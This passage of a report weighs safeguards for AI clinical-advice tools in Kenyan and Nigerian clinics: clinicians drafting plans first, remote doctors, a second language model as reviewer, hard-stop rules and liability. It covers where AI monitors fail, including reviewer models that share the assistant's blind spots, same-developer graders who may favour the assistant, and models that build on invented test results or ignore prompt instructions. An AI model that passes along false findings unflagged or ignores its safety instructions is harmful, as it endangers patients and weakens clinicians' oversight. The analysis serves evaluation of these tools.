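| Regulator or other outside authority | Power to make a supplier fix or withdraw a tool | Specialist staff | May lack legal authority over the tool |

### A plan before the advice

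A health worker who decides on a plan before seeing the model's advice has something to compare the advice with. Health workers in the Kano trial did this and were still poor at separating good advice from bad. They might have done even worse if they had seen the advice first, but the trial can't show this because it didn't test that order.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared showing physicians an AI suggestion before and after they made their own diagnosis. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each, with suggestions from an AI system that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians gave their own diagnosis before they saw the suggestion. Others saw the suggestion first and later reconsidered with it hidden. The amount of explanation also varied, from a prediction alone to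 a rationale written by a language model.

The researchers called physicians deferential if they never got a case right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who read a language model's rationale, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, calls this "particularly strong deference". But each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had about 19 physicians, so the difference is about four people and could easily be due to chance. The order made no clear difference to the physicians' final accuracy (2 points, with a margin of error of about 7).

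It is also hard to judge from this test whether a physician is deferential. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who ignored the AI but couldn't identify the two or three conditions it got wrong would still count as deferential. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a more reassuring result, that incorrect AI advice did not mislead clinicians, but the low starting point weakens this result too, because people who are nearly always wrong on a task have little accuracy to lose.

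Health workers still have good reason to write their plan before seeing the model's advice, because the draft shows what they would have done alone. A later reviewer can then separate the mistakes that the advice introduced from those it failed to correct. Over several months, the drafts would also show whether the health workers' skills were fading.

Writing a draft before seeing the advice takes time. Brey and colleagues describe a rural nurse who might treat more than 70 patients a day, so one extra minute per patient would add more than an hour to the day. A nurse under that pressure may type anything to get to the advice, and a draft written that way is of little use.

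### A doctor at a distance

One of the two clinics in the Kano trial already has a doctor available by telemedicine at all times, so this arrangement is feasible in a city. Neither the trial nor the large Kenyan studies measured what such calls achieve.

The number of doctors such a service needs depends mostly on what triggers a call. These estimates assume 1,000 visits a day, ten minutes per call, and doctors who each take calls for eight hours.

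| What triggers a call | Share of visits | Calls a day | Doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health worker would refer the patient (Kano) | 77% | 770 | 16 |
| Advice changes a prescription (Kano) | 54% | 540 | 11 |
| Visit is about to end in red (Penda, end of the 2025 study) | 20% | 200 | 4 |
| Random choice | 2% | 20 | Less than half of one |

The Kano shares are probably higher than an ordinary clinic would see, because many of the cases were unusually difficult. Even so, the second row shows a problem with Xu and colleagues' suggestion to seek a second human opinion automatically when AI advice substantially changes a clinician's assessment. A clinic would have to limit these second opinions to a short list of serious changes, such as cancelling a referral.

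Calling a senior doctor only about visits that are still red takes fewer doctors but misses most mistakes. At Penda, only about a quarter of treatment errors were in visits where the last treatment response was red. If health workers decide when to call, the service will miss cases where they are confident but wrong. A few calls each day about randomly chosen visits would catch very few errors directly, but they would show the clinic what its other triggers were missing.

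Supervising every conversation would remove the need to choose which ones to review. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which a physician supervised 100 urgent care patients' conversations with AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, and could stop any conversation. This is a sensible way to test a new system, but it takes about as much of a doctor's time as seeing the patients would.

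Remote doctors can also read a sample of records after the visit. Finding rare harm this way takes many hours, and reviewers may miss what a doctor in the room would have seen. In the 59 Kano cases that academic physicians reviewed from notes, their agreement with the on-site physician on short-term harm was barely better than chance (kappa of 0.06 for one reviewer and 0.03 for the other). Agreement was higher on long-term harm (0.28 and 0.32), and higher still on which plans would lead to the greatest loss of healthy life (0.35 and 0.55).

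Some of the disagreement arose because the on-site physicians were stricter than the academics. They saw a risk of short-term harm in 90% of the unassisted plans, compared with 50% for the academics. The researchers had also picked unusual cases. Still, the pattern suggests that a clinic with little time for review should ask reviewers to look for severe or lasting harm instead of grading every part of the visit.

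### A second model as reviewer

Having a second language model check every visit would cost very little. The best evidence on this comes from Korom and colleagues, who had two OpenAI models rate Penda's records using the same instructions as physicians. For the history and examination, the models' scores were within one point of a physician's in about 87% of cases, compared with 78% for two physicians. This is a lenient test, because a grader that gave every record a 3 out of 5 would be within one point of every physician who gave a 2, 3 or 4. On the stricter question of whether the history contained an error, the models agreed with physicians only slightly more than physicians agreed with each other.

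Better agreement with physicians doesn't prove that a model has better judgement. It may agree because it makes fewer careless mistakes than they do, or because it shares their biases, such as a preference for longer notes.

The models also found larger benefits from AI Consult, but only in some parts of the visit:

| Relative fall in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
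|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 46.5% (42.5 to 50.2) | 46.4% (42.5 to 49.9) |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 9.9% (6.8 to 12.9) | 13.7% (9.5 to 17.6) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 19.4% (15.5 to 23.2) | 16.4% (12.7 to 19.9) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 21.5% (19.4 to 23.7) | 19.1% (17.1 to 21.1) |

The models' and physicians' results are similar for tests and diagnosis and differ most for the history, where AI Consult had pushed clinicians to write more. This fits Korom and colleagues' suspicion that clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. Physicians' random mistakes could also have hidden part of the benefit, but those mistakes should have shrunk all four results by a similar amount, because physicians disagreed with each other about equally on all four parts. The physicians' intervals are wide, though, so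 the pattern is only suggestive.

OpenAI made the model inside AI Consult and both models that graded its effect, and it paid for the study. Models from one developer may have learned from similar data and similar ideas of a good answer, so the graders could score the assistant's habits favorably even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Penda could check this cheaply by having models from two or three other companies grade the same records.

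The Kano trial provides some evidence that a model does not automatically favour advice from a related model. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the harm in health workers' plans before and after feedback from another OpenAI model. Like the on-site physicians, GPT-5 found no clear benefit from the feedback. But it would have worked very badly as an alarm, because health workers would soon stop reading warnings that appeared for almost every patient. GPT-5 saw a risk of short-term harm in 96% of the unassisted plans, compared with 52% for the physicians, and a risk of long-term harm in 57%, compared with 9%.

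A second model also helps less if it misses the same things as the first. Suppose an assistant fails to flag 100 of 1,000 dangerous plans. A reviewer that misses 10% of dangerous plans, independently of the assistant, would miss 10 of those 100. If the two models have similar gaps and the reviewer misses 60 of the 100, six times as many dangerous plans go undetected. Wind and colleagues found such shared gaps in their radiology test.

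Both models also depend on the same record. Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which models given an invented test result, sign or diagnosis built on it in 50% to 82% of cases instead of flagging it. In another test they cite, average accuracy fell from 71% to 38% when the question included a plausible falsehood. If a health worker records a normal breathing rate without counting it, a second model is unlikely to detect this.

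A clinic could still use a second model to choose which records a doctor reads. Before relying on it, the clinic should test it on real mistakes made by the first model, and count how many it catches and how many sound plans it wrongly flags.

### Rules that block dangerous orders

Clinicians can close the pop-up for a red alert in AI Consult and carry on. A hard stop, by contrast, blocks the order until the clinician changes it or somebody else authorises it. Ordinary software can impose hard stops for mistakes that are simple to define, without waiting for a language model to answer.

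Several known failures at Penda and in Kano were of this kind:

- AI Consult did not noticeably reduce dosing errors at Penda. Ordinary software can compare a dose with a child's weight every time.
- Simple rules could have caught two of the mistakes in Penda's safety reports that AI Consult missed. A list of forbidden medicines could have stopped the unsafe prescription in early pregnancy, if the pregnancy was in the record. A rule that no visit can close with an unaddressed positive result could have caught the overlooked *H. pylori* test.
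- For the infant with low oxygen saturation who died, a fixed threshold in the electronic record could have demanded a referral or a call to a doctor as soon as someone typed the number.
- A rule against giving malaria medicine without a positive test would have blocked the Kano plan in which a health worker deleted the test but kept the medicine.

An instruction in a model's prompt is less binding because the model can fail to follow it, as the model in Kano sometimes did with its instruction on high blood pressure.

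Clinicians need to be able to override every hard stop. Abaluck and colleagues note that treating without a test can be right when no test is available or the patient's life is in danger. If clinicians can override the stop by typing a reason, those in a hurry will type anything. A call to a remote doctor is a better safeguard, and it gives the doctor a short, well-defined question to answer.

Mandatory referral is harder to get right. If a list of danger signs required referral for 5% of the 9,691 patients in the Kenyan trial, about 485 would be referred. Even if they included all 33 patients who died or went into hospital, about 14 of every 15 referrals would be for patients who did neither. The trial excluded obvious emergencies, so that proportion would be lower among all patients. But each unnecessary referral may cost a family a day's wages and a bus fare, and some families won't go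 the next time they are referred.

Another way to limit the assistant's scope is to send doubtful cases to a person. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an autonomous primary care system whose main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the cases that passed a confidence threshold, and in 87.0% of those that failed it. They rightly object that quoting only the first figure makes the system look more accurate than it is. But the threshold did filter out 82% of the diagnoses that later proved unrelated to the right one. In a clinic with a doctor on call, it would be useful for choosing which cases the doctor should review, even though the system's diagnosis would turn out to be fine in most of them.

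The same study excluded patients with several problems or a very uncertain diagnosis, who need this protection most. Other models barely became more cautious when most of a patient's history was missing, so a clinic shouldn't rely on a model's confidence alone. The clinic could also withhold the assistant's advice until certain facts are in the record, such as a child's temperature and breathing rate.

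Penda learned from its earlier reminders that fixed rules can't replace the model's broader advice. Brey and colleagues therefore recommend combining structured logic taken from guidelines with a language model, which can work with ordinary notes.

### Who answers for harm

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope. The trial therefore did not need a Kenyan equivalent of the US exemption for testing an unapproved device.

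According to Agweyu and colleagues, an ethics committee, two county governments and the national research commission approved the trial. The Ministry of Health and the Digital Health Agency had approved Penda's earlier study. But these approvals were for research, and Penda decided by itself to introduce the tool as part of its quality work. Kenya's data protection law also applies, but it covers patients' information, not whether the advice they get is sound.

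The board's decision concerned one product in one country, so it doesn't show how Rwanda, Nigeria or India would classify a similar assistant, or how Kenya would treat one that advises patients directly. Brey and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's 2023 guidance on regulating AI for health as a baseline, but no one can enforce such guidance until a government puts it into law. A regulator of these tools would also have to decide what counts as a new product, since a clinic can change the model or its instructions in an afternoon.

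In the Kenyan trial, the treating clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions. This rule is simple and familiar, and it gives clinicians a reason to question bad advice, but it is less fair when the fault lies in something they can't inspect. EasyClinic supplies AI Consult's electronic record, Penda wrote its instructions, and OpenAI supplies its model. When the infant died, the alerts may never have reached the clinician's screen, in which case the rule would blame the clinician for a software fault.

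Brey and colleagues warn that introducing AI without training, supervision and clear accountability can "shift liability onto clinicians already under strain". It may also make clinicians less willing to overrule the assistant. The software records every red alert, so a clinician who wrongly rejects one leaves written evidence of the mistake, while one who follows bad advice can at least say that the software recommended it. If clinicians expect managers or courts to reason this way, complying is safest for them, even when they think the alert is wrong.

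A contract could divide responsibility more sensibly. The software supplier would be responsible for alerts that fail to appear, the clinic for its instructions and for acting on known problems, and the clinician for decisions made when the tool is working. The model's developer would have to give notice of changes and help investigate serious errors. Patients would also need someone to complain to and a right to have the log examined, because they never see the alerts.

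Funders can insist on such terms where regulators have not acted. Brey and colleagues propose five tests for these tools, including evidence from real clinics, outputs that others can trace and correct, and protection for the workforce. They write that failing any of them "should slow down scale-up". Two of the four work for the Gates Foundation, which could make the tests a condition of joining Horizon1000.
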